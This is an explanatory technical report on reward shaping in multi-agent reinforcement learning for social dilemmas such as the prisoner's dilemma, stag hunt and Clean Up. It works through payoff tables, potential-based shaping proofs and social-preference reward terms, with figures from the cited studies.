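# Reward shaping in social dilemmas: when the added reward outweighs the game's payoffs

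## Social dilemmas and the rewards added to them

A social dilemma is a game in which each player can gain by defecting, even though all do better if everyone cooperates. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of farmers who routinely give their animals antibiotics. Each farmer benefits, but resistance to the drugs grows for everybody. Researchers study such dilemmas with learning agents, which are programs that adjust their behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward. Agents trained on the game's payoffs alone usually learn to defect, so researchers often add a reward during training, such as a bonus for cooperating or a share of what the partner earns. This practice is called reward shaping, and agents trained this way often do cooperate. How much researchers can learn about the dilemma from that cooperation depends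 on how large the added reward is relative to the game's original payoffs.

### The game in numbers

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
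| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns T (temptation) = 4 for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) = 3 for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) = 1 for mutual defection, and S (sucker) = 0 for cooperating with a defector. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) gives these payoffs as its standard case, and this report uses them as its running example.

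Willis and colleagues produce the same table from two rules. A player who defects collects 1, and a player who cooperates gives the partner 3. Defecting therefore yields 1 more than cooperating, whatever the partner does (4 against 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 against 0 if not). This makes defection a dominant action for both players, meaning that it is best whatever the others do.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. When both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. When only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. When both defect, a player who switches drops from 1 to 0, so mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium. It is also the worst outcome for the pair, since social welfare, measured simply as the sum of the payoffs, is 6 when both cooperate,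 4 when one defects and 2 when both defect.

Players have two separate motives to defect. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear is P − S, the loss avoided by defecting against a defector. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses both words only for these payoff differences, not for feelings, and this report does the same. In the running game, greed and fear are both 1. Two other classic games each have only one of these motives, with payoffs again taken from Leibo and colleagues.

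| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed | Fear | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate; both defect |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | one cooperates, the other defects |

In the stag hunt, a player gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator, so the only reason to defect is the risk that the partner will. In chicken, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst outcome, so the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. The two-player volunteer's dilemma, in which one player has to make a sacrifice for both to benefit, has similar incentives, since each player does best to volunteer only if the partner won't.

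These neighbouring games matter because an added reward changes the four payoffs an agent trains on, which can turn one game in the table into another, or into a game outside the table. *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation* gives an example from chicken. Agents with an added achievement motive in effect play a transformed game in which cooperating is dominant, and simulated pairs move towards mutual cooperation.

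### Why independent learners usually defect

A reinforcement learner acts, receives a reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, describe two main families of method. In Q-learning the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward for taking action a in situation s, and after each step moves that estimate part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

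Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ the next situation, α the learning rate and γ a discount on future reward; the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the probabilities of the actions directly, raising those that led to higher returns. An "independent" learner applies such a rule to its own reward and treats the other learner as part of the environment.

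Suppose that in the running game a player's partner currently cooperates with probability y. Cooperating then earns the player 3y on average, and defecting earns 4y + (1 − y) = 1 + 3y, which is 1 more whatever the value of y. The player therefore learns to favour defection however often the partner cooperates, and because the partner is learning in the same way, y falls. Each player loses 3 when the other switches to defection, but the loss is the same whether the player cooperates or defects, so it gives no reason to prefer cooperating.

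Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) ran this experiment on the same payoffs in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*. Two simple gradient learners each started out cooperating a quarter of the time. After 4,000 episodes, the probability of mutual cooperation was 0.004%, averaged over ten runs, and the pair's total payoff was 2.02 out of a possible 6.

Whether Q-learners end up defecting can depend on how long they train and on the game's payoffs. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that Q-learners with no memory of past moves end at the Nash equilibrium in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, provided they keep exploring. Convergence can take extremely long, and the time grows faster than exponentially when the discount factor is high. Over a finite run, the outcome depends on the payoffs. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022)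 simulates Q-learners that can each put two dollars into a shared pool, which multiplies the money by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and splits it evenly. Greed and fear, the two motives to defect, both equal 2 − g in that game. The learners settle on mutual defection only when g is low and both motives are therefore strong.

Memory weakens the result further, because a player who remembers the last round can answer defection with defection, so mutual defection is no longer the only equilibrium. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, find settings in which Q-learners with one round of memory spend most of their time in cooperative strategies. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulate 2,500 selfish gradient learners that respond to their partner's previous move. The whole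 population ends in unconditional defection if the learners share one learning rate, but it approaches a forgiving form of tit-for-tat and cooperates at a high rate if their learning rates vary enough. None of these learners had any reward added, so an experimenter who adds one and then observes cooperation needs to know what the same learners do without it.

### Dilemmas played over many steps

In a matrix game, cooperating is a single move. Leibo and colleagues objected that real dilemmas unfold over time, and that cooperativeness is a property of a whole pattern of behaviour and is often a matter of degree. Their sequential social dilemma is a game played over many steps in a simulated world. To test whether a world qualifies, they sort behaviours into cooperative and defecting ones, measure the long-run payoffs when these are played against each other, and check whether T, R, P and S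 satisfy the same inequalities as in a matrix dilemma: R is above P, R is above S, 2R is above T + S, and at least one of greed and fear is positive. Work on shaping often uses two such worlds.

In Commons Harvest, agents walk around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Each agent does best in the short run by eating quickly, but the group does best if its members hold back. The agents can also fire a beam at one another. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses a version with seven agents in which the shooter loses 1 and the target loses 50.

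Clean Up also gives a reward of 1 per apple, but the apples stop growing when waste fills a river some distance from the orchard. Cleaning the river restores growth but earns the cleaner no reward, so each player would rather be in the orchard while someone else cleans. The dilemma is therefore about contributing to a shared resource, rather than showing restraint in using one, as in Commons Harvest.

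Independent learners do badly in both games. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, report that their baseline agents, playing in groups of five, failed to find a good outcome for the group in either one. Mohamed and colleagues see the same with a newer algorithm, whose agents rarely clean. Neither game has a small payoff table that shows its equilibria, and agents must learn how to cooperate, so even establishing that the game is a dilemma requires training agents. For Clean Up, Hughes and colleagues compared the returns of free-riders built without the ability to clean with those of agents that could clean. The second group cleaned only after the researchers added a small share of the group's reward to each agent's own, so the measurement of the dilemma already depended on a shaping term.

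### The trained reward

Nearly all of these additions fit one formula:

trained reward = base payoff + λ × shaping term

The base payoff is the reward defined by the original game. The shaping term is any reward added during training, whether it is called intrinsic, social, moral or auxiliary. The agent learns from the sum of the base payoff and the shaping term multiplied by λ, the shaping strength. Researchers may report either this sum or the base payoffs alone, and one can rise while the other falls. The value of λ means little without the units of the shaping term, because doubling the term and halving λ leaves the sum unchanged. The base payoffs should therefore be compared with the product of λ and the shaping term.

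Researchers add such terms for three purposes.

The oldest reason for adding rewards is to speed up learning. When reward is rare, an agent may explore for a long time before it finds any, and rewards for partial progress can guide it. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design (2026)* points out that the added signal can change which behaviour is best. One form, potential-based shaping, provably avoids this, but much practical shaping consists of plain bonuses for events. A bonus for each piece of waste removed in Clean Up would help agents discover cleaning, but it would also reward them directly for cleaning and so weaken the dilemma they were meant to solve.

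A second purpose is to give agents social preferences, so that each agent's reward depends on how the others fare. The added term may reward an agent when others earn more, or it may penalise inequality. Hughes and colleagues penalised inequality, with one weight on the penalty for earning less than others and another on the penalty for earning more. Their best results came with weights of 5 and 0.05, respectively. With a weight of 5, an agent whose recent earnings are one apple below everyone else's loses 5 at that step, while eating an apple gives a reward of 1. An aversion to inequality does not by itself determine that ratio. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, note that researchers in this area justify the form of their social terms carefully but usually choose the size by trying several values.

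Other researchers add rewards to change incentives, as a legislator would with a tax or a subsidy. Baumann and colleagues placed a separate planning agent outside the game and let it give each player a reward or punishment of up to 3. In the running game, mutual cooperation rose to 98.7% because greed and fear both fell below zero once the extra rewards were included, so the learners were no longer in a social dilemma. When the planner was switched off and training continued, mutual cooperation fell to 0.48%, but it stayed at 99.6% in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the base game. Willis and colleagues object that reward shaping in general often leaves the source of the extra reward unexplained, and that self-interested, independent agents may have no reason to adopt it. This objection matters much more for a proposal to steer real systems than for a study of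 what a given preference would do.

The size of the added reward matters for all three purposes, but researchers do not always consider the base payoffs when choosing it. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets (2026)* trains agents to schedule household appliances and adds a cooperation reward whose formula contains a constant described as "a large positive number". With this reward, the agents reach the socially better equilibrium more often.

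The running game shows what "large" can do. Let the shaping term be 1 whenever a player cooperates and 0 otherwise, so that λ is simply a bonus for cooperating. The row player's trained rewards are then:

| Bonus | Partner cooperates: cooperate / defect | Partner defects: cooperate / defect | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 | defect |
| 0.5 | 3.5 / 4 | 0.5 / 1 | defect |
| 1.5 | 4.5 / 4 | 1.5 / 1 | cooperate |
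| 5 | 8 / 4 | 5 / 1 | cooperate |

A bonus of 0.5 reduces greed and fear but leaves defection dominant. A bonus of 1.5 exceeds both and makes cooperation dominant, but the base payoffs still matter, because the same bonus would fail in a game where defecting yielded 2 more than cooperating. With a bonus of 5, cooperating is the best action in every game whose base payoffs lie between 0 and 4, whatever those payoffs are, because a cooperator receives at least 5 and a defector at most 4. This includes a game where cooperating always yields 0 and defecting always yields 4, in which there is no dilemma and cooperation benefits nobody.

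## Shaping that leaves the equilibria unchanged

In the running game, a bonus of 5 for cooperating is enough by itself to determine the outcome. Potential-based shaping, by contrast, leaves the game's equilibria unchanged at any strength. Researchers who find cooperation under this kind of shaping can therefore rule out that the added reward created a new equilibrium, but only if they meet the conditions of the proof, which are easy to violate.

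### How the added rewards cancel

The idea came from work on single learners. Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal and, as Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) recount in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, the cyclist learned to ride in a loop and collect the shaping reward over and over. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules out such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. The shaping term for a move from s to s′ is then

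F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. Moving to a more promising state earns a reward, and moving back costs one. Over an episode of three moves, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

When the discounted shaping rewards are added up over N moves, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, leaving γᴺ times the final state's potential minus the starting state's potential. If the task goes on forever, the final state's term shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer has to set the final state's potential to zero.

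The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the learner started. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The same holds from any later state s, where the long-run value of every action falls by Φ(s). Raising the shaping strength λ makes no difference, since λF is the potential-based term for the potential λΦ.

### From one learner to a game

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the argument to several learners. If the strategies of all players but one are fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary single-learner problem, and the shaping shifts the return of each of its strategies by the same −Φ(s₀). Its best replies therefore don't change, and neither do the game's Nash equilibria. This holds whether one player or all of them receive the shaping term,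 even if each has a different potential.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, independently proved the same result and added that the potential-based form is necessary as well as sufficient. "Necessary" here means only that for any term without this form, there may exist some game, with its own moves and payoffs, whose equilibrium the term changes.

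They construct such a game with three states. Player 1 can go from the first state to the third directly or through the second, and the other players' actions have no effect. Suppose the detour earns Δ more shaping reward than the direct route. A potential-based term could not produce this difference, because both routes start and end in the same states. Now let the base payoff be Δ/2 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. Player 1 prefers the direct route by Δ/2 in the base game and the detour by Δ/2 in the shaped game.

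A designer needs the potential-based form to guarantee that a term is safe in every game, but a term of another form may do no harm in a particular game. The bonus of 0.5 for cooperating is not potential-based, yet defection remains dominant in the running game, where greed and fear are both 1. If both were 0.4, the same bonus would make cooperation dominant. For single learners, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that some harmless terms in any non-trivial environment are not potential-based.

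### Consequences for the prisoner's dilemma

A one-shot matrix game has a single state and ends after one round, so a potential-based term adds −Φ(s₀) to all four payoffs. With a potential of −10, a cooperator receives 13 or 10 and a defector 14 or 11. Defecting still yields 1 more, as it would with a potential of −1,000. If one-shot players cooperate after training with a supposedly potential-based term, either the term is not potential-based or the players have not finished learning.

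In a repeated game, players who remember the last round can be in different states, so the shaping term can vary with their actions. Suppose the potential is 10 after mutual cooperation and 0 after anything else, with γ = 0.9. The term then gives a player 0.9 × 10 = 9 for reaching mutual cooperation, 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 for each further round of it, and −10 for leaving it. At this discount, receiving −1 in every round forever is equivalent to receiving −10 at once, so the term gives a player who looks far enough ahead no reason either to stay or to leave.

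A learner at the start of training does not look that far ahead. It receives 9 for arriving and loses 10 for leaving, and these rewards affect how it explores. Since the repeated game has both cooperative and uncooperative equilibria, these early rewards can influence which one the players reach, but they cannot create a new one.

Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, put this to use with the payoffs of the running game. They enumerated all sixteen deterministic strategies that depend only on the previous round, and checked which of them are a best reply to a copy of themselves after every possible history. Three qualify:

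- always defecting;
- "grim", which cooperates only after a round of mutual cooperation;
- "Pavlov", which cooperates if the two players made the same move in the last round and otherwise defects.

Tit-for-tat does not qualify, because after a partner's defection it retaliates even though going back to cooperation would earn it more.

Two Pavlov players earn by far the most of the three pairs, so Babes and colleagues used the long-run value of playing Pavlov as the potential. Leaving aside random exploration, both players cooperate from then on after matching moves, and 3 per round at γ = 0.9 is worth 30. After a mismatch, they both defect once and then cooperate, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. A player who defects on a cooperating Pavlov partner gets 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2, slightly less than the 30 for cooperating, so cooperation holds. With a temptation payoff of 5, defecting would be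 worth 30.2 and cooperation would fail. Players would then need two rounds of memory for a mutually beneficial equilibrium, as Babes and colleagues note, and no potential can substitute for the extra memory.

They gave these values to a Q-learner as its starting estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) had proved that this leads to the same updates throughout learning as adding the shaping term to the reward at every step. The shaped learner then played 40,000 rounds against an ordinary Q-learner, and separately against a partner that always cooperates. The table shows payoffs per round, averaged over the last 5,000 rounds of each of 1,000 runs.

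| Strategy | Against a Q-learner: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Against a constant cooperator: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.51 | 2.78 | 2.92 | 3.97 |
| Q-learning with shaping | 2.25 | 2.79 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| Always cooperate | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 3.00 |

Shaping hardly changed the median and slightly lowered the upper quartile. It improved the bad runs, in which two plain Q-learners often got stuck well short of cooperation. This is expected of a term that only influences which equilibrium the players find. In the last column, the partner never retaliates. There the shaped learner defected and earned almost 4, as the unshaped one did, so it still responded to the temptation to defect. A learner with a bonus large enough to make cooperation dominant would have cooperated and earned 3.

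However, the result is sensitive to the learning rates. The shaped learner's rate was 0.01 and its partner's was 0.02. Babes and colleagues report that if the partner learns too slowly, the shaped learner adapts to the partner instead of leading it, and the advantage disappears.

Devlin and Kudenko found a much larger effect in a coordination game. The first player either takes a safe option worth 9 or moves to a state where the pair earns 10 for choosing the same action and loses 10 for choosing different ones. Unshaped learners reached the best outcome 72% of the time. Potentials that rose towards coordination brought this to 100%, and potentials that rose towards miscoordination brought it to 0%. In the latter case, the pairs took the safe option rather than learning to miscoordinate, which is not an equilibrium. Agents settled on miscoordination only when the researchers replaced the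 potentials with plain rewards for entering states, including 30 for the miscoordinated one.

### Where the guarantee stops

Shaping is equivalent to choosing the starting estimates, so it matters for as long as they do. For a single learner that is guaranteed to converge, the starting estimates affect only how long learning takes. Several learners adapting to one another have no such guarantee. Devlin and Kudenko, who extended Wiewiora's proof to this case, point out that the joint behaviour these learners reach can be very sensitive to initial beliefs. Starting estimates can also matter because training runs are finite. Memoryless Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma can take extremely long to reach the equilibrium, so cooperation at the end of a run may result from how the run began.

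Even with a perfect potential, a learner can fail to converge within a finite run. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained a Q-learner to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each square as its potential. It learned fast when all its estimates started at zero, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. If the estimates start too high, the learner has to try every action before it can identify the good one, and if they start too low, it keeps repeating whichever poor action it tried early. Adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state can correct this, but the right constant depends on both the base payoffs and the starting estimates.

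*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) analyses tasks that end, where the final state's potential stays in the total reward unless the designer sets it to zero. Suppose a one-shot prisoner's dilemma ends in a state with potential 5 if the player cooperated and 0 if not. With no discounting, the shaping term is a plain bonus of 5 for cooperating, so it is no longer guaranteed to leave the equilibria unchanged. In a long episode, discounting makes the leftover potential tiny as valued at the first move, but it is still large for moves near the end. If the potential in Clean Up rose with the cleanness of the river, agents would be rewarded in the last few steps for cleaning too late to grow any apples. Müller and Kudenko stress that the final potential must also be set to zero when a time limit cuts an episode short.

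The shaping term and the learner must also use the same discount factor. In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) trained agents in a simulated factory with a factor of 1 in the shaping term and 0.95 in most of the learners. They acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee, but a further experiment with matching factors suggested to them that the practical effect was negligible. In a dilemma, the effect may not be negligible. With the earlier potential of 10 after mutual cooperation, an undiscounted shaping term adds nothing when agents stay in mutual cooperation, but it should subtract 1 per round if the learner discounts at 0.9. In effect, R rises from 3 to 4, the same as T, and greed falls to zero. With a potential of 20, R becomes 5 and each round is a stag hunt.

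The size of the potential affects learning even though it does not change the equilibria. Müller and Kudenko derive limits for tasks in which reaching the goal earns 1 and every other step earns 0. In these tasks, potentials that span a range of more than 1 mislead the learner about where to end the episode. In another version of the grid, every step cost 1 and the corrected potentials were large and negative. Because the final state has a potential of zero, ending an episode anywhere brought a large reward, even when time had run out. Some learners kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out. Runs either converged very quickly or did not converge within the training budget. With unlimited training, the learners would have found the goal, as the theory implies.

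### Turning an ordinary bonus into a potential

Much useful advice takes the form "reward this action", which is not a difference of potentials. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such advice into one. The agent learns a second value function from the advice with its sign reversed, and uses that function as a potential that depends on actions as well as states and changes during training. Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that this method can change which policy is best.

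The flaw appears in the running game if the advice is a bonus of 5 for cooperating. The learned potential of cooperating tends to −5, and the shaping term subtracts it, so the agent still receives the bonus of 5. To undo this, the agent must add the current potential back whenever it compares actions. Behboudian and colleagues tested this correction on a four-square grid. When the advice pointed away from the goal, only the corrected method settled on the best route. When the advice was good, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent without advice. They recommend using the advice to influence the choice of action instead of adding it to the reward, and fading out that influence over training.

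Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, convert a bonus into potential-based shaping by taking it back later. In the simplest version, the agent receives its bonuses until the last step of the episode, when their total is deducted, adjusted for discounting. The proof requires that the bonus at any step does not depend on the agent's later actions. In a prisoner's dilemma of ten rounds with γ = 0.9, a bonus of 5 for cooperating in the first round would lead to a deduction of 12.9 in the tenth. Forbes and colleagues regard the delay as an advantage, because the agent has difficulty learning that the bonuses are worthless in the long run and keeps using them as hints. In an experiment on a dilemma, the delay is a hazard, since players could cooperate for much of the training only because they have not yet connected the deduction with the bonus.

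These conversions can also reduce performance. In the 2025 paper, Forbes and colleagues tested this method, a generalisation of it and the fading method on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are very rare. None of the three did better than the unconverted exploration bonus. Their alternative uses the agent's estimates of long-run value and adjusts the bonus only where it would change which action is best. For a player facing a fixed partner in the running game, this rule would cut a bonus of 5 for cooperating to just under 1, so that defecting is still slightly better. The proof is for a single learner, and in practice the rule depends on accurate value estimates.

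### Recent work with many agents

Recent multi-agent papers invoke the guarantee to justify rewards from large pretrained models. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train teams in a football simulator. The potential is a model's score for how well an image of the pitch matches a text instruction, such as one describing cooperative attacking play. A larger model chooses between instructions during training. The potential is zero in the final state, and Ma and colleagues prove that the Nash equilibria do not change. They also report a higher win rate and play that better fits human common sense. If the equilibria are the same, the shaping term can have changed the style of play only by steering teams towards one equilibrium rather than another, or by influencing teams that had not reached one.

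*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for working out which member of a team deserves credit for its success. A multimodal model is given what two agents see and predicts which is contributing more. The method combines many of these comparisons into a score for each agent, uses the scores as potentials and sets them to zero at the end. Simulated robots trained this way completed three tasks, including herding sheep, more often than robots trained with any of the comparison methods.

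Wang and colleagues cite the 2015 conversion as a safe way to embed arbitrary rewards, despite the flaw that Behboudian and colleagues found in it. The flaw does not affect Wang and colleagues' own term, because its potential depends on the state and the time but not on the action. They limit their claim of invariance to "stationary transitions", but transitions are not stationary from any one agent's point of view while its teammates are still learning. In both studies the agents share their team's reward, so no agent can gain by defecting on its teammates, and the results concern exploration, not greed or fear.

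## How added terms turn one game into another

An added reward changes the game agents effectively play. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, describe this change with two terms from social psychology. The "given matrix" lists the payoffs set by the rules, and the "effective matrix" lists what each outcome is worth to the player once the reward is added.

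To see how a shaping term changes a dilemma, one fills in the effective matrix and, as in the base game, compares cooperating with defecting, first against a cooperator and then against a defector. If, against a cooperator, cooperating yields at least as much as defecting, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If cooperating yields more against both, it is dominant, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. The term's equilibrium threshold for each comparison is the smallest strength at which that comparison favours cooperation. The two thresholds often differ, and some terms never make cooperating the better response to a defector, whatever their strength.

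### A bonus for cooperating

For any payoffs, a bonus of λ for cooperating gives the row player the trained rewards below. The column player's are the mirror image.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R + λ | S + λ |
| **Defect** | T | P |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once λ reaches T − R (greed), and cooperating is the better reply to a defector once λ exceeds P − S (fear). Both thresholds are 1 in the running example, so a bonus of 0.5 left defection dominant and a bonus of 1.5 made cooperation dominant.

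If greed and fear differ, a cooperation bonus whose size is between the two produces either chicken or a stag hunt. Raising T to 5 makes greed 2 and leaves fear at 1. With a bonus of 1.5, a player then gets 4.5 for cooperating and 5 for defecting if the partner cooperates, and 1.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting if the partner defects, so the game is chicken. Raising P to 2 instead makes fear 2 and leaves greed at 1, and the same bonus produces a stag hunt. In chicken, both pure-strategy equilibria have one player cooperating and the other defecting, so a cooperation rate of one half need not mean that training failed.

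A bonus that players receive only when both cooperate raises R and nothing else. It removes greed at the same threshold of 1, but fear stays at 1 no matter how large the bonus is, so any bonus above the threshold produces a stag hunt.

### A penalty for betraying a cooperator

A designer could instead subtract λ from a player's reward for defecting on a partner who cooperated in the previous round. The rewards used in training then depend on that round, and the players must remember it.

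| Partner's previous move | Partner cooperates: cooperate / defect | Partner defects: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 3 / 4 − λ | 0 / 1 − λ |
| Defected | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |

When λ is above 1, a player who looks only at the current round does best by copying the partner's previous move, which is tit-for-tat. If two such players both start by cooperating or both start by defecting, they keep making that move. If one starts by cooperating and the other by defecting, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2 per round. Neither ever incurs the fine, because each defects only on a partner who defected the round before.

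Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under any fine, whether 5 or 5,000, because the fine doesn't apply when both players defect. Against a partner who always defects, a player who cooperates once loses 1. The partner is then fined for defecting, but that doesn't change the cooperating player's payoff.

A large fine makes it less plausible that a partner would always defect. A partner who avoids the fine would cooperate in the next round, so the player could give up 1 now and collect 4 then. If the two kept alternating, the player would do better than under steady defection for any discount factor above 1/3. However, learners who have settled on mutual defection incur the fine only when one of them happens to explore, so they have little chance to discover this.

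### A weight on the partner's payoff

Prosocial rewards, reward sharing and many versions of social value orientation make part of a player's reward depend on what the partner earns. With an other-regarding weight w, the reward used in training is (1 − w) times the player's own payoff plus w times the partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | (1 − w)S + wT = 4w |
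| **Defect** | (1 − w)T + wS = 4 − 4w | P = 1 |

The weight w changes the reward only in the two outcomes where the players' payoffs differ. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when w is at least (T − R)/(T − S), and cooperating is better against a defector when w exceeds (P − S)/(T − S). Both thresholds are 1/4 in the running game, where defecting raises the player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the partner's by 3. At w = 1/4, the gain is weighted by 3/4 and the loss by 1/4, so they cancel.

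At w = 1/2, each player's trained reward is half the pair's total payoff, so the players share one goal and no conflict of interest remains. At w = 1, each player trains only on the partner's payoff, so T and S swap. The exploited cooperator then receives a reward of 4 and the defector receives 0.

The same preference can have different coefficients, depending on how it is written. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) leaves the player's own payoff at full weight and adds α times the partner's. Since α = w/(1 − w), the threshold of 1/4 becomes 1/3, and w = 1/2, where the players share a goal, becomes α = 1. Willis and colleagues instead use the share of their own reward that players can keep, which is 3/4 in this game. In each version, a player's coefficient changes only that player's own table. If one player is above the threshold and the other is selfish, the first cooperates, the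 second defects, and their base payoffs are 0 and 4.

"Social value orientation" refers to two different reward terms in this literature. Mohamed and colleagues use a linear one, which adds α(cos φ × own outcome + sin φ × others' average outcome) to the agent's own reward. In a one-shot game for two players, α = 1 and φ = 45° give w = 0.29, just above the threshold. Raising α at that angle moves w towards 1/2 but never past it.

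McKee and colleagues instead give each agent a target angle. An outcome's angle is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own, and the agent's penalty is proportional to the distance between this angle and its target. In the running game, the angle is 45° when both players make the same move, 90° for a cooperator whose partner defects, and 0° for that defector. An agent with a 45° target therefore incurs no penalty for mutual defection, which remains an equilibrium at any penalty strength. A 90° target penalises mutual defection too, and it makes cooperation dominant once the penalty for 45° of error exceeds 1.

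That threshold is a strength of about 1.27 if the angle is in radians and 0.022 if it is in degrees, and the formula McKee and colleagues give does not state the unit. They chose strengths of 0.2 for a version of Harvest and 0.1 for Clean Up. Those strengths would leave the running example a prisoner's dilemma if the angle is in radians, but would make cooperation dominant for agents with a target of 90° if it is in degrees.

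The agents trained in populations of 30 and played in groups of five. The table gives the group's average return and an equality score, which is 1 if all agents earn the same.

| Targets in the population | Harvest: return | Harvest: equality | Clean Up: return | Clean Up: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
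| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The poor results at 45° are what we would expect from the matrix, since agents can meet that target when everyone earns equally little. But McKee and colleagues chose the strengths using populations with a target of 90°, and other strengths might have suited the 45° agents better.

The low equality of the pure altruists has a different cause. Every agent wanted the others to have the apples, but some agents still had to eat them. A few specialised in collecting the reward, against their own preferences, while most supported the group. In mixed populations, where the agents' preferences already differed, the typical agent did better. The median return in Harvest was 27.8 for mixed populations and 15.8 for uniform ones, and in Clean Up it was 14.4 and 4.2. These figures average over all the targets tested, so they do not compare mixed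 and uniform populations at the same average target.

### Altruism combined with fairness

At w = 1/2, a split of 4 and 0 is worth exactly as much as a split of 2 and 2. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, add a preference for equal splits by changing the weighted average to

trained reward = [ (1 − w) × ownᵖ + w × partnerᵖ ]^(1/p)

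With p = 1, this is the ordinary weighted average, and lower values of p make unequal outcomes worth less. Wei and colleagues write ρ for p and treat negative rewards separately. After searching over settings, they gave the partner a weight of 0.7 in both of their games and set p to 0.2 in Clean Up and 0.6 in Harvest. In a single round of the running game, those settings give the following rewards.

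| p | Partner cooperates: cooperate / defect | Partner defects: cooperate / defect | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / 1.20 | 2.80 / 1 | cooperation dominant |
| 0.6 | 3 / 0.54 | 2.21 / 1 | cooperation dominant |
| 0.2 | 3 / 0.01 | 0.67 / 1 | stag hunt |

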